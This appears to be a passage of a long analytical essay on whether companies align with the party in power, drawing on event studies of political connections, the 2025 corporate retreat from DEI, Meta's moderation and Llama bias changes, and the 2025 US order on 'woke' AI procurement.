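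Ben & Jerry's is an example of a protected board whose political decisions hurt shareholders. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, according to Fortune (2026). The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board members could do "whatever they wanted", however much it hurt the parent company. Unilever eventually got around the board by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee.

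OpenAI's staff defeated its board much faster. In November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, as they were legally entitled to do. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and Altman was back within days. Most of those directors lost their seats. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, but an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust.

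Besides any loyalty they felt to Altman, the employees had a financial reason to want stability. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Directors with no financial stake therefore lost to people who had one but could not vote them out. Anthropic's trustees might face the same problem if they tried to replace the company's leaders over a political decision that most of the staff supported.

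## Does siding with the government pay shareholders?

If companies follow the party in power, shareholders should gain from their company's ties to the government. If companies stay neutral, it should be because those ties hurt shareholders or help them too little to justify the trouble. Economists have tested these predictions since at least 1990, mostly with event studies. The main difficulty is that companies choose their ties. A company that donates heavily to Republicans may prosper under them because it donated, or it may have donated because Republican policies suit its business. The best studies therefore use political news that companies didn't cause and investors didn't expect.

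### Suharto's health

President Suharto ruled Indonesia for three decades, and his children and allies owned large businesses. Between 1995 and 1997, rumours that he was ill unsettled the Jakarta stock market six times. Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001) used these episodes to estimate what his favour was worth to companies. A Jakarta consultancy had rated how much each of the country's 25 largest business groups depended on political connections, from 1 (least) to 5 (most). Fisman gave each of the groups' 79 listed companies its group's rating.

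In all six episodes, the more dependent companies did worse. In July 1996, returns were 0.95 percentage points lower for each extra point on the scale, so the best-connected companies did about 3.8 percentage points worse than the least connected.

The rumours only made Suharto's departure more likely, so these losses understate the full value of the connections. Fisman found that the gap between companies widened when the whole market fell further. Investment bankers most often told him that the market would fall 20% if Suharto died suddenly. His estimates then imply:

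extra loss per point ≈ 0.19 + (0.28 × 20) ≈ 5.8 percentage points

The top and bottom of the scale are four points apart, which implies a gap of about 23 percentage points. Fisman cautions that this calculation goes far beyond the events he observed. But investors were probably right that the connections mattered. According to the World Bank paper *Does Democratization Promote Competition?*, companies connected to Suharto lost substantial market share after he resigned.

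Indonesia is an extreme case because one man had great power over business and no opposition party was likely to replace him at the next election. American companies deal with a less centralised government, and the party in power changes often.

### Surprises in Washington

In early 2001 each party had 50 US senators, and Republicans controlled the Senate through the vice president's tie-breaking vote. That May, Senator Jim Jeffords of Vermont left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control. Rumours of his departure first appeared in the media six days before he announced it, and were widely reported only two days before.

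*The Jeffords Effect* (Jayachandran, 2004) compared how the shares of 498 large US companies performed that week with how much "soft money" each had given. Soft money meant unlimited donations to the national parties, which Congress banned in 2002. For every $250,000 a company had given to Republicans, its shares lost about 0.8%. Donors to Democrats seemed to gain about half as much, but this result was not statistically significant. Jayachandran estimates the news shifted about $97 billion in market value.

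The results imply that a company lost about $2,300 in value for each dollar it had given to Republicans. Donations alone were probably not worth that much, or every company would have donated. A more likely explanation is partly that companies that would have benefited from Republican policies anyway gave more to Republicans. When Jayachandran compared companies in the same industry, the link between donations and percentage returns largely disappeared, though her estimates in dollars changed less. She leaves open whether the donations themselves had any effect.

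Policy can matter a lot to companies with no special connections. Knight's *Are Policy Platforms Capitalized into Equity Prices?* studied 70 companies that stood to gain from either George W. Bush's or Al Gore's policies in the 2000 presidential election. Share prices implied that a Bush presidency would make the companies he favoured worth 3% more and those Gore favoured worth 6% less. A tobacco company could therefore gain from a Bush victory even if it had never given him money or praised him.

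In *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009) looked at directors' personal ties instead. They classed an S&P 500 company as Republican if at least one director had a past tie to the Republicans and none had a tie to the Democrats, and the reverse for Democratic companies. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR reported that the Republican companies gained nearly 3% in the week after the 2000 election, while the Democratic companies lost nearly 3%.

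The disputed vote count in Florida was a further test. On 8 December, a Florida court ordered a recount, which helped Gore. The Democratic group gained 1.45% and the Republican group lost 1.26%. On 13 December, the day after the US Supreme Court stopped the recount, the Democratic group lost 1.63% and the Republican group gained 0.32%. The companies' boards hardly changed in those five days, so the reversal must reflect the candidates' chances or other news. However, a company that benefits from Republican policies may be more likely to recruit Republican directors.

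Goldman and colleagues also found that share prices rose when companies nominated politically connected directors, whichever party was in power. This is better evidence for having contacts than for siding with the government. The results may not apply in other countries. *Do Election Results Affect the Value of Politically Connected Firms?* (Janssen, 2014) ran a similar test on the 2005 German election, when Angela Merkel replaced Gerhard Schröder as chancellor, and found that connections had little effect.

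### Donors to narrow winners and losers

Very close elections are more like an experiment, because luck helps decide who wins. In *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, Akey (2013) studied 13 special elections, held to fill seats in Congress that became vacant mid-term, each won by five percentage points or less. Companies that donated to the winners and losers were similar in size, profitability and other respects, so any difference in their share prices afterwards probably came from the result.

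Shares in companies that had donated to the winner did between 1.7% and 6.8% better over the following days than shares in companies that had donated to the loser, depending on the method. The published version, Akey (2015), reports a difference of 3%. The difference came mostly from losses among companies that had backed the loser. Companies that gave to both candidates saw no significant change, which supports the argument for hedging. Special elections with wider margins showed no difference between the two groups of donors.

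A corporate PAC could give each candidate at most $10,000 per election cycle, so the donation alone can't explain a 3% difference. Akey thinks the donation is a sign of a broader relationship. These companies spent $19 on lobbying for each dollar they gave to sitting members of Congress, and about a third employed a former government official.

Even a company with strong ties to a politician may not get what it wants. Before John Thune became a senator in 2005, he lobbied for a railroad company, DM&E, which also donated to his campaign. In his first year in office, he added a provision to a transport bill that let the company apply for nearly $2.5 billion in federal funding. But the government rejected the application as too risky for taxpayers.

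Akey's result rests on only 13 elections, and a much larger study contradicts it. In a Cato Institute research brief, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch report applying the same idea to nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. Share prices moved almost identically whether companies had backed narrow winners or narrow losers. The researchers got a similar result when they used betting odds to track Senate candidates' chances. Their data rule out an average benefit of more than 0.3% of a company's value, a tenth of Akey's published estimate.

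Akey's special elections have an advantage because few other political results came out on the same day. But a small sample can produce a large effect by chance, so the bigger study is a better guide to what a typical donation is worth. The bigger study doesn't show that donations are worthless. For a company worth $20 billion, a benefit of 0.1% would be $20 million, far more than the donation.

### Meetings at the White House

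Access to the president's staff may be worth more than a tie to one member of Congress. In *All the President's Friends*, Brown and Huang used White House visitor logs to identify 2,401 meetings between officials and executives of large and medium-sized US companies from 2009 to 2015. The companies' average abnormal return was 0.38% from the day before a meeting to ten days after it, or $76 million for a company worth $20 billion.

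The return was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Barack Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, compared with 0.27% for the others. Supporting the president seems to have helped, but companies that hadn't favoured him still gained from a meeting. Brown and Huang also found that companies received more government contracts and better treatment from regulators after the meetings, relative to similar companies.

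Executives may visit the White House just when good news is already on the way, such as a contract close to signing. But CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that share prices didn't rise significantly around cancelled visits. That makes coincidence less likely, though a company might cancel a visit because its plans had gone badly.

The benefit depended on who was president. When Donald Trump unexpectedly won in November 2016, companies with access to the Obama administration did about 0.70% worse over three days than otherwise similar companies. The losses were concentrated among companies that had supported Obama.

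The presidency also matters more to investors than either chamber of Congress. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz estimated in *Party Influence in Congress and the Economy* that a change of control in one chamber moves markets only 10% to 30% as much as a change of party in the presidency. A company that can please only one part of the government therefore has the most reason to please the president.

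### The 2024 election

Researchers can follow election odds every day instead of waiting for a single surprise. In *Political Capital*, Aktuğ and Torul (2025) tracked Trump's chance of winning in 2024 using prices on Polymarket, where people bet on events with cryptocurrency. They compared 71 listed companies, classing each as Republican or Democratic by which party received more than half of the donations from its PAC and employees.

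When Trump's chance of winning rose by one percentage point, a gap opened between the share prices of Republican and Democratic companies, reaching about 0.3% after 45 trading days. A five-point rise would produce a gap of about 1.5%. With odds from PredictIt, another betting site, the gap was about 0.2% per point. Most of the gap came from falling share prices at Democratic companies, while those of Republican companies held steady.

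Forty-five trading days is about nine weeks, long enough for other news to affect prices. The two groups also differ by industry. Six of the seven energy companies counted as Republican, and Aktuğ and Torul found some of the strongest effects in energy and defence. Trump favoured drilling, so an oil company could expect to do well under him whoever its employees donated to.

Donations linked to technology companies went mostly to Democrats, who received 91% at Google, 86% at Microsoft, 84% at Amazon and 83% at Meta. These figures include donations by individual employees, so they don't necessarily reflect what the companies wanted. But if investors thought a Trump presidency put the companies at risk, managers had a financial reason to improve relations with him. All four companies donated to his inauguration weeks after the election. Aktuğ and Torul's results cover only earlier donations,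 so they can't show whether these later ones helped.

### Politically active companies with lower values

Some researchers think political activity often benefits managers at shareholders' expense. An executive might enjoy meeting senators, want a government job later or use company money to support personal beliefs. *Corporate Political Donations* (Aggarwal, Meschke and Wang, 2012) examines 1,381 listed companies that gave their own money to parties and political groups between 1991 and 2004. Each additional $10,000 in donations was associated with a return 0.074 percentage points lower the following year, or $740,000 less for a company worth $1 billion.

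Aggarwal and colleagues argue that donations are a symptom of poor management. The donations are far too small to cause such a loss on their own. Donors tended to be large, slow-growing companies that had spare cash and spent less on research. They also bought more companies, and investors reacted worse to their purchases than to those by non-donors.

*Corporate Politics, Governance, and Value Before and After Citizens United* (Coates, 2012) also found that, in most industries, large US companies that were politically active had lower valuations, and their shareholders had less power over managers. Of the chief executives in office in 2000 who had retired by 2011, 11% later obtained political positions. But Coates found no link between political activity and company value in industries that depend heavily on government or regulation, where almost every company is politically active. An AI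 company seeking government contracts may have more in common with companies in those industries.

In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court let companies spend unlimited amounts of their own money on political advertising, as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Coates found that companies that had been politically active in 2008 were worth less than others in 2010. He takes this as evidence that political activity was at least part of the cause.

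Other studies of the ruling disagree. In their review of research on politics and finance, Akey and colleagues cite one study in which politically active companies gained when the court announced its decision and another that found no significant effect. Albuquerque, Lei and colleagues (2019) found in *Citizens United vs. FEC and Corporate Political Activism* that connected companies did worse than others. They estimated that the ruling reduced the value of a political connection by $6.9 million, which implies that connections had some value before it. According to the review, they think the value fell because the new forms of spending made existing connections less useful, rather than because managers were wasting money.

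Political connections can also hurt companies. Akey and colleagues note that during the Arab Spring, the protests that spread across several Arab countries from late 2010, Egyptian companies tied to groups competing for power lost value when protests made their group less likely to win. Politicians can also ask for favours in return. Politically connected companies in France hired more people in closely contested areas in election years and were less profitable.

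Akey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that connections generally increase shareholder value. That is a reasonable reading of the event studies, but the effect may vary widely. Connections seem most valuable where one official has a lot of power over a company, and much less valuable for an ordinary American company that donates to a congressional candidate.

### Connections are different from values

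Most of these studies measure whether a company has connections, which it can build without adopting a party's values. Milyo (2012), in *Stock Market Reactions to Political Events*, accepts that party control strongly affects some companies' value but questions how much event studies can show about the usefulness of connections.

Adopting a party's values could be worth more to shareholders than a political connection, because a politician may want that more than a donation. It could also hurt them much more. Few customers know who sits on a company's board, but anyone who asks a chatbot about immigration can see its answer. Employees may also object more to changing the product than to a donation. The closest evidence on values is that share prices fell slightly after partisan tweets, but most of those tweets weren't attempts to please a government.

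Shareholders couldn't use Brown and Huang's results to predict how they would fare if an AI company made its chatbot friendlier to a president. The results would give them a rough idea of what the president's goodwill was worth, but not of how many customers or engineers the company would lose by making the change.

### Evidence on short-termism

Share price gains after political news may not last. Aggarwal and colleagues found that companies that had donated to the winning party gained on the day after an election, but found no benefit over longer periods. Returns over a year are noisier than returns over a day, so a small lasting benefit could be hard to detect.

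The best-known evidence that managers think short term comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), in which John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. To make earnings smoother, 78% said they would give up some value, though most of them would give up only a small amount.

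Executives described what they would do to meet earnings targets, so the survey doesn't show how they treat political risk. But the two problems are similar, because a government contract can raise earnings this year, and the executive who won it may leave before the next president takes office.

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, is a leading critic of the idea that short-termism seriously harms the American economy. In *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018), he argues that if it did, we should see companies cutting research across the economy, but research spending has been rising. Investors have also paid high prices for technology companies whose largest profits were years away. If one company gives up a good project to please shareholders, another company or a private investor can take it on.

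Roe's argument is compatible with the survey because it concerns the whole economy, and many managers could make small short-sighted decisions without much effect on national research spending. His point about technology companies matters more here, since investors who bought shares in Anthropic's record offering were paying largely for future profits. Such investors have reason to care whether a company will still be on good terms with the government in ten years, but they may misjudge political risks, which are harder to price than research.

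### A two-period example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose siding with the government brings a company 100 in contracts and favourable decisions, and costs it 40 in lost customers and staff. The other party has a 0.5 probability of winning the next election, and if it wins, it will punish the company with a loss of 150. The discount factor is 0.9, so a loss of 1 after the election counts as a loss of 0.9 today.

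net gain now = 100 − 40 = 60

expected penalty = 0.9 × 0.5 × 150 = 67.5

total = 60 − 67.5 = −7.5

Siding with the government brings a gain of 60 today, so an owner who looks only at today does it. A patient owner also counts the later effects, which turn the gain into an overall loss of 7.5, and so stays neutral.

Small changes reverse the patient owner's decision. Siding with the government pays if the other party's chance of winning falls below about 44%, or if the current government would punish a neutral company by more than 7.5. If the election is four years away, a discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to an interest rate of about 2.7% a year. An investor who wants 8% would use a factor of about 0.74, which reduces the expected penalty to 55 and leaves a gain of 5. So a company that sides with the government isn't necessarily short-sighted.

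The example also shows a weakness of event studies. When the company sides with the government, its value falls by 7.5 if investors take the later penalty into account, but rises by 60 if they ignore it. A rise in the share price could therefore mean either that the decision was good for shareholders or that investors were as short-sighted as the managers.

A later fall doesn't show whether investors foresaw the risk either. Far-sighted investors would have subtracted half of the 150 penalty before the election, and the company would lose the remaining 75 if the other party won. The losses that Brown and Huang found after Trump's victory in 2016 are therefore consistent with investors having understood the risk all along.

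### What would settle the question

A better test would start with dated changes in what companies sell or how they operate, rather than with donations or directors. Researchers would compare companies that moved towards a new government's positions with similar companies that didn't, and count lost customers and staff as well as new contracts. They would also follow both groups until the other party returned to power. If parties returning to power rarely punish companies that sided with their opponents, the 150 in the example is too high, and patient owners would often choose to align with the government.

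Researchers could test whether short-termism leads companies to side with the government by comparing companies whose executives can soon sell their shares with companies whose executives must hold them for years. If it does, the first group should side with the government more often, especially when the opposition has a good chance of winning the next election. If both groups behave alike, ordinary profit-seeking or the owners' own politics would be a better explanation.

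There are too few leading AI companies for this kind of comparison to work well among them alone. Evidence about them will have to come mainly from what each company changed, when, and what it stood to gain or lose.

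## Why companies changed course in 2025

Around the time Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, many large American companies cut back diversity programmes they had promoted a few years earlier, and Meta loosened its rules on what people may post. Both reversals suited the new government. But some customers, investors and judges had turned against the same policies since 2023, so companies may have been responding to that opposition rather than to the change of government.

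Corporate diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes range from staff networks to executive bonuses tied to the make-up of the workforce. The four views of corporate politics lead to different predictions about which companies would drop these programmes and when.

| View | When companies should retreat | Which companies should retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stay neutral | Once DEI becomes controversial, whoever governs | Those with customers in both parties |
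| Companies follow the party in power | After the November 2024 election | Federal contractors and companies that need official approval |
| Companies follow investors, customers and staff | Gradually, as these groups change their minds | Those that depend on people who dislike DEI |
| Founders and controlling owners decide | At different times | Those whose owners dislike DEI |

### When the retreat began

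Companies were losing enthusiasm for DEI well before the election. Mentions of it in annual reports rose quickly from 2020 and peaked in 2022, according to a New York Times count described in HotAir's *DEI is Being Written Out of Corporate Filings* (2025). Governance Intelligence reports that 45% of the top 100 companies linked some executive pay to DEI goals in 2025, down from 83% in 2023 and the third yearly fall in a row.

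Several events in 2023 could explain this. The Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action in college admissions, and ESG Dive dates companies' cutbacks from that decision, although the ruling did not cover employers. Conservatives boycotted Bud Light over an advertisement featuring a transgender person. Target faced one backlash over its Pride merchandise and another when it reduced the range, according to AP (2025). Demand for sustainable funds was also falling, and Cassidy and Kempf had found that companies posted more Democratic-sounding tweets as the money in those funds grew. Joe Biden was still president, so a wish to please the White House can't explain the cutbacks at this stage.

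The early decline was small compared with what followed. Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy, in *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*, counted references to diversity in the annual reports of S&P 500 companies. In 2024, 97% discussed diversity in some form and 90% used "DEI" or a similar term. Among the 417 companies that had reported by the end of March 2026, the figures were 55% and 8%. In 2025, 19% of companies had removed the subject entirely, so slightly more than half of the removals came in the second year.

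Climate language seems to have had a different history from DEI language. Holland and Im report in *Corporate Culture Messaging and National Politics* that companies began "green-hushing", or saying less about the environment, in 2023. The Institute for Sustainable Finance found that DEI terms in S&P 1500 companies' filings fell by nearly 25% between 2024 and 2025, and contrasted this with climate and environmental language. Sustainable funds consider both subjects, so a loss of interest among their investors doesn't easily explain why DEI language fell so sharply.

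### Federal contractors

On 21 January 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to combat "illegal" DEI in private companies. His order also required federal contractors to certify that they had no DEI programmes that broke anti-discrimination law, but it did not define which programmes did. That May, the Justice Department said it would enforce this through the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false statements to obtain government money. In April 2026, IBM paid more than $17 million to settle such a case over conduct going back to 2019, without admitting wrongdoing. Delikat and colleagues also describe an order of March 2026 that extended the certification to subcontractors.

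The timing of the announcements is consistent with these threats. McDonald's, Meta and a few banks changed their policies between the election and the order, anticipating a backlash, according to ESG Dive. Target and BlackRock changed theirs after the order. Verizon agreed to cut back DEI to help win approval for its $20 billion merger with Frontier Communications, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

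Federal contractors cut back their inclusion efforts more than other companies did, as we would expect if companies were following the government. In a survey by New York University and Catalyst, a group that promotes women's advancement at work, 51% of federal contractors had reduced their inclusion efforts, while 52% of companies without federal contracts were increasing theirs, according to ESG Dive. Contractors may differ from other companies in their industries and staff, but a general change in public opinion should have moved both groups in the same direction.

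Executives at contractors were also more likely to report growing fears. In early 2025, 74% of them said they had become more worried about DEI lawsuits, enforcement and shareholder proposals since the inauguration, compared with 55% of all executives surveyed, according to Bloomberg Government's *C-Suites Delay DEI Rollbacks Despite Trump Enforcement Threat* (2025). The Institute for Sustainable Finance found that DEI language declined in both Republican and Democratic states, and most at larger companies. If local customers and staff had driven the decline, it would probably have differed more between states, whereas large companies are easy targets for regulators everywhere.

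Companies can obey a government without agreeing with it, and many changed their wording more than their programmes. *DEI in Transition* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes companies dropping explicit DEI terms to reduce legal and reputational risk. Delikat and colleagues found that 75% of the companies that still discussed diversity in 2026 used the word "inclusion". But in February 2026 the head of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law warned the 500 largest companies in a letter that renamed programmes could also be illegal.

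### Polarization and what executives say

Holland and Im's 2025 paper offers some support for the view that companies go quiet when politics becomes more divisive. They measured how often executives talked about integrity, teamwork, innovation, quality and respect on earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors, from 2002 to 2021. They classed each company as probably Republican or probably Democratic based on the politics of the place where it was headquartered.

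After polarization began rising in 2010, both Republican and Democratic companies talked less about their culture. Language about innovation fell by about 10% at the Republican companies and 3% at the Democratic ones. Companies based in battleground states, where executives hear more from both sides, did not change how they talked about culture. Holland and Im found no consistent change in related outcomes, such as patents for innovation, and conclude that executives were changing their message rather than how the company operated.

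Holland and Im's other main result is that, compared with Democratic companies, Republican companies talked more about their culture under George W. Bush than under Barack Obama. They attribute this to pride and optimism when executives' own side governs. The result doesn't fit the idea that companies court the president, because a company trying to win over a president from the other party would have reason to talk more about its culture during his term. However, the study can't show how executives reacted to the threats of 2025, and most of the values it measures are uncontroversial.

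### Target and Costco

Target and Costco made opposite choices in the same week. On 23 January 2025, Costco's shareholders rejected a conservative think tank's proposal that the company assess the risks of its DEI practices, with more than 98% of shares cast against it, according to AP's *Costco defies Trump's DEI order and embraces diversity* (2025). The next day, Target announced that it was scaling back its own programme.

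Civil rights leaders and Black clergy called for a boycott of Target. Over the following three weeks, visits to its stores were 4%, 8.6% and 3.9% lower than a year earlier, while visits to Costco rose, according to Retail Brew's *Foot traffic fell at Target after it backtracked on DEI* (2025). Target's comparable sales, which leave out newly opened shops, fell 3.8% in the first quarter, Fortune reported. Its chief executive, Brian Cornell, blamed the reaction to the January announcement, falling consumer confidence and possible tariffs, but said the company could not reliably separate their effects, according to Modern Retail (2025).

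Target also had problems unrelated to politics. Its profit fell 19% in the quarter that ended on 1 November 2025, and the retail analyst Neil Saunders told Fortune (2026) that missing stock and a worse experience in its shops were putting customers off. Comparable sales rose 5.6% in the same quarter of 2026, which D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Target reports strongest quarterly sales gain in five years*, attributes to new products, faster delivery and lower prices. This recovery suggests that Saunders was at least partly right.

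Boycotts rarely last this long. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports that store visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks of bad publicity, and names Target as an exception. Target's managers may have expected anger over DEI to pass as quickly as anger at retailers usually does.

Shareholders didn't demand that companies retreat from DEI. Yahoo Finance (2025) reported during that year's annual meeting season that no proposal for or against DEI had won a majority. The farm machinery maker Deere received one proposal from each side, and its board opposed both, according to Governance Intelligence's report on the Costco vote. These votes are weak evidence that investors liked DEI, since many may just have trusted the board, but they count against the idea that managers cut programmes because shareholders told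 them to.

### Did retreating help shareholders?

Hanna Folsz and Jacob Grumbach compared S&P 500 companies that kept their DEI commitments after the January order with those that cut them. They sorted the companies in four ways, using executives' statements, annual reports, shareholder votes and an outside database, and measured abnormal returns against companies of similar size in the same industry, according to HR Dive. Share prices did equally well in both groups. The average difference in revenue was 0.00, according to HRD's *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing*. When Trump criticised Apple by name for keeping its policies, its shares dipped that day and then recovered.

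Grumbach's conclusion that companies gave way for no financial gain may be too strong, because companies chose for themselves whether to retreat. If those with the most federal business retreated and those with the least held out, both groups could have chosen well, and their shares would still have performed alike. Dropping DEI may also have worked like insurance, which pays nothing in a year without a loss. But IBM is on Folsz and Grumbach's list of companies that retreated, and the government still pursued it for its earlier conduct.

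Classifying companies by whether they kept DEI is also difficult. Folsz and Grumbach count JPMorgan Chase among those that did, but Yahoo Finance reported that the bank had removed almost all mentions of DEI from its annual report and renamed its programmes. Errors like this would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Investors had earlier seemed to value DEI. Briscoe-Tran and Siegel (2025), in *Do investors value DEI?*, studied Florida's Stop WOKE Act, which restricted DEI programmes in private companies. When the state announced it in December 2021, affected companies lost 0.4% to 1.2% of their value relative to other companies, and the effect reversed in August 2022 when a federal court blocked enforcement. Some of the loss may reflect the expected cost of fighting a hostile state government, so the result doesn't isolate the value of DEI.

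Customers matter more than the Berkeley averages suggest, but a stance can lead some to spend more and others to spend less. Jacob Conway and Levi Boxell used card payments to track spending after 116 prominent stances by companies, in a study summarised in BFI's *Consuming Values* (2026). For a stance that a quarter of consumers had heard of, political donors who agreed with it spent about 19% more at the company that month, and donors who disagreed spent about 12% less. If each group had been spending $100, the total would rise from $200 to $207. Opponents would have to have been spending more than about 1.6 times as much as supporters (19/12) before the stance reduced total spending. The same position can therefore help one company and hurt another, and Target seems to have misjudged its customers.

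There is little evidence here that controlling owners determined whether companies changed course. Among companies without a controlling owner, Target and IBM cut back on DEI, while Apple and Microsoft did not. Companies that gave way to Trump on one matter also didn't necessarily give way on others. Disney kept its DEI commitments, although its subsidiary ABC News had agreed to pay $15 million towards Trump's presidential library to settle a defamation suit.

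### Meta's new content rules

Zuckerberg (2025) announced Meta's changes in a video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, on 7 January, 13 days before the inauguration. Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and let users add corrections to posts instead, as X does. It would lift many restrictions on discussing immigration and gender, and start recommending political posts again. It would limit its automatic filters to illegal content and serious violations, and require a higher level of confidence before they removed anything. It would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them.

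Meta also rewrote its hateful-conduct policy that day. CNN (2025) reported that users could now, for example, call women household objects or property, or allege that people were mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation.

Each view predicts something different about Meta's rules. A neutral company would adopt rules that users in both parties could accept, and wouldn't change them because of an election. A company following its users would change the rules when users asked. If Meta was following the party in power, it should have acted soon after the election and on the subjects Trump complained about. If its controlling owner was deciding, the rules should have changed when his opinions did.

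Zuckerberg's main argument was that Meta removed too many harmless posts. Even if the filters wrongly censored only 1% of posts, he said, that would affect millions of people. He admitted that stricter standards of proof would let more harmful material through. The digital rights group EFF (2025) agreed that automated moderation had made many kinds of mistakes, including some that suppressed LGBTQ content. Those mistakes were a good reason to change the filters, and would have been under a Democratic president too. But they don't explain the new hateful-conduct policy, which EFF called concerning, because it changed what the rules allowed rather than how accurately Meta enforced them.

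He also said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased, that the restrictions were out of touch with mainstream opinion, and that users were starting to ask for more political content. He said the elections felt like a "cultural tipping point". An election reveals what the public thinks, so a company following its users might react to one. But Trump won the popular vote only narrowly, and roughly half of Meta's American users presumably still disagreed with him, so the change in users' views was much smaller than the change in which party held power.

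Zuckerberg openly sought the government's help. He said Meta would work with Trump to push back against foreign governments that were "going after American companies", and that it could do so only with American support. European rules could affect Meta's profits for many years, so seeking this help isn't necessarily short-termist, but it is risky because the help depends on one president.

Zuckerberg also accused the Biden administration of pushing for censorship. If that pressure worked, Meta was following the party in power before 2025 as well. Meta's fact-checking fits this pattern less well. Zuckerberg said the company adopted it in response to press criticism after Trump's victory in 2016, and Meta kept it throughout Trump's first term.

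The view that owners decide explains how Meta could change so quickly, since Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, but it explains the timing less well. He said he had believed in free expression all along and cited a speech he gave five years earlier, but he could have dropped the fact-checkers at any time after that speech.

### The settlement with Trump

Three weeks after the video, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. *Meta will pay $25 million to settle Trump lawsuit* (Miller and Madhani, 2025) reports that about $22 million was to go to Trump's future presidential library. Trump had raised the case with Zuckerberg over dinner in Florida in November 2024, and two months of negotiations followed.

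Meta settled even though its lawyers had rejected the central claim in Trump's lawsuit, that the company had acted on behalf of the government. NPR's *Meta agrees to pay Trump $25 million to settle lawsuit* (2025) reports that they said it made "little sense" to infer this from a few remarks by members of Congress. Companies often settle weak lawsuits to save time and legal fees. But this settlement did nothing for Meta's users or advertisers, and a wish for better relations with the president explains it more easily than the other three views do.

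### Political bias in Meta's AI

In April 2025 Meta extended its argument about bias to AI. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which introduced a new family of language models, Meta said that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics because of the training data available on the internet. Meta said it wanted Llama to explain both sides of an issue without favouring either.

Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. It gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok. Meta did not list the questions, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

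Independent research described by Harrison (2025) supports Meta's starting point, finding that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. But Llama was an odd model to correct first, because an earlier test had found that it gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). Experts told Axios that Meta seemed to be catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI.

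The neutral view predicts fewer refusals. The timing is less informative than it is for the content rules, because training takes long enough that Meta may have begun some of this work before the election. But the announcement took far less time to write, and its wording matched Republican complaints.

That same month, the conservative anti-DEI activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the Capitol riot and called him a white nationalist. They settled in August, weeks after Trump signed an order on political bias in AI. Starbuck became a consultant to Meta on political bias and made-up information in its AI, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. In a joint statement, he and Meta said the company had already made "tremendous strides".

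Any company would want to stop its chatbot from falsely accusing people of crimes, whatever their politics. But correcting the false claims about Starbuck did not require his advice on political bias in general. He described his role as "a voice for conservatives". A company seeking balance might well want a conservative adviser, but it would also want one from the left.

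## Does government pressure change what AI companies build?

Meta took on Starbuck as an adviser weeks after Donald Trump signed an executive order against political bias in AI. No federal law sets rules for how chatbots should answer political questions, so officials have pressed companies through government purchasing, consumer protection law and public criticism.

### The July 2025 order

Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agency heads to buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles.

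- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

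The order is milder than its title suggests because the exception at the end lets sellers meet the neutrality principle by being open about their judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt or evaluation results. A developer that told its model to use one side's preferred terms for abortion might comply by showing users the instruction.

The order binds agencies and affects companies only through the contracts they sign. It says the government should be reluctant to regulate how AI models work when companies sell them to private customers. But a company that breaks the terms of its contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. Trump also wanted the order to have a wider effect, and when he signed it, he encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according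 to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order's main example of biased AI is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, which matches the Gemini episode of February 2024. Michigan Public (2025) reported that preventing such episodes had become a priority for two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan. Google had paused the image feature 17 months before the order.

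### What sellers must disclose

OMB issued its guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance covers every language model that an agency buys, including models inside other software. It exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

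Every seller must provide the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested it, materials that help people use it, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Leading developers already publish most of this.

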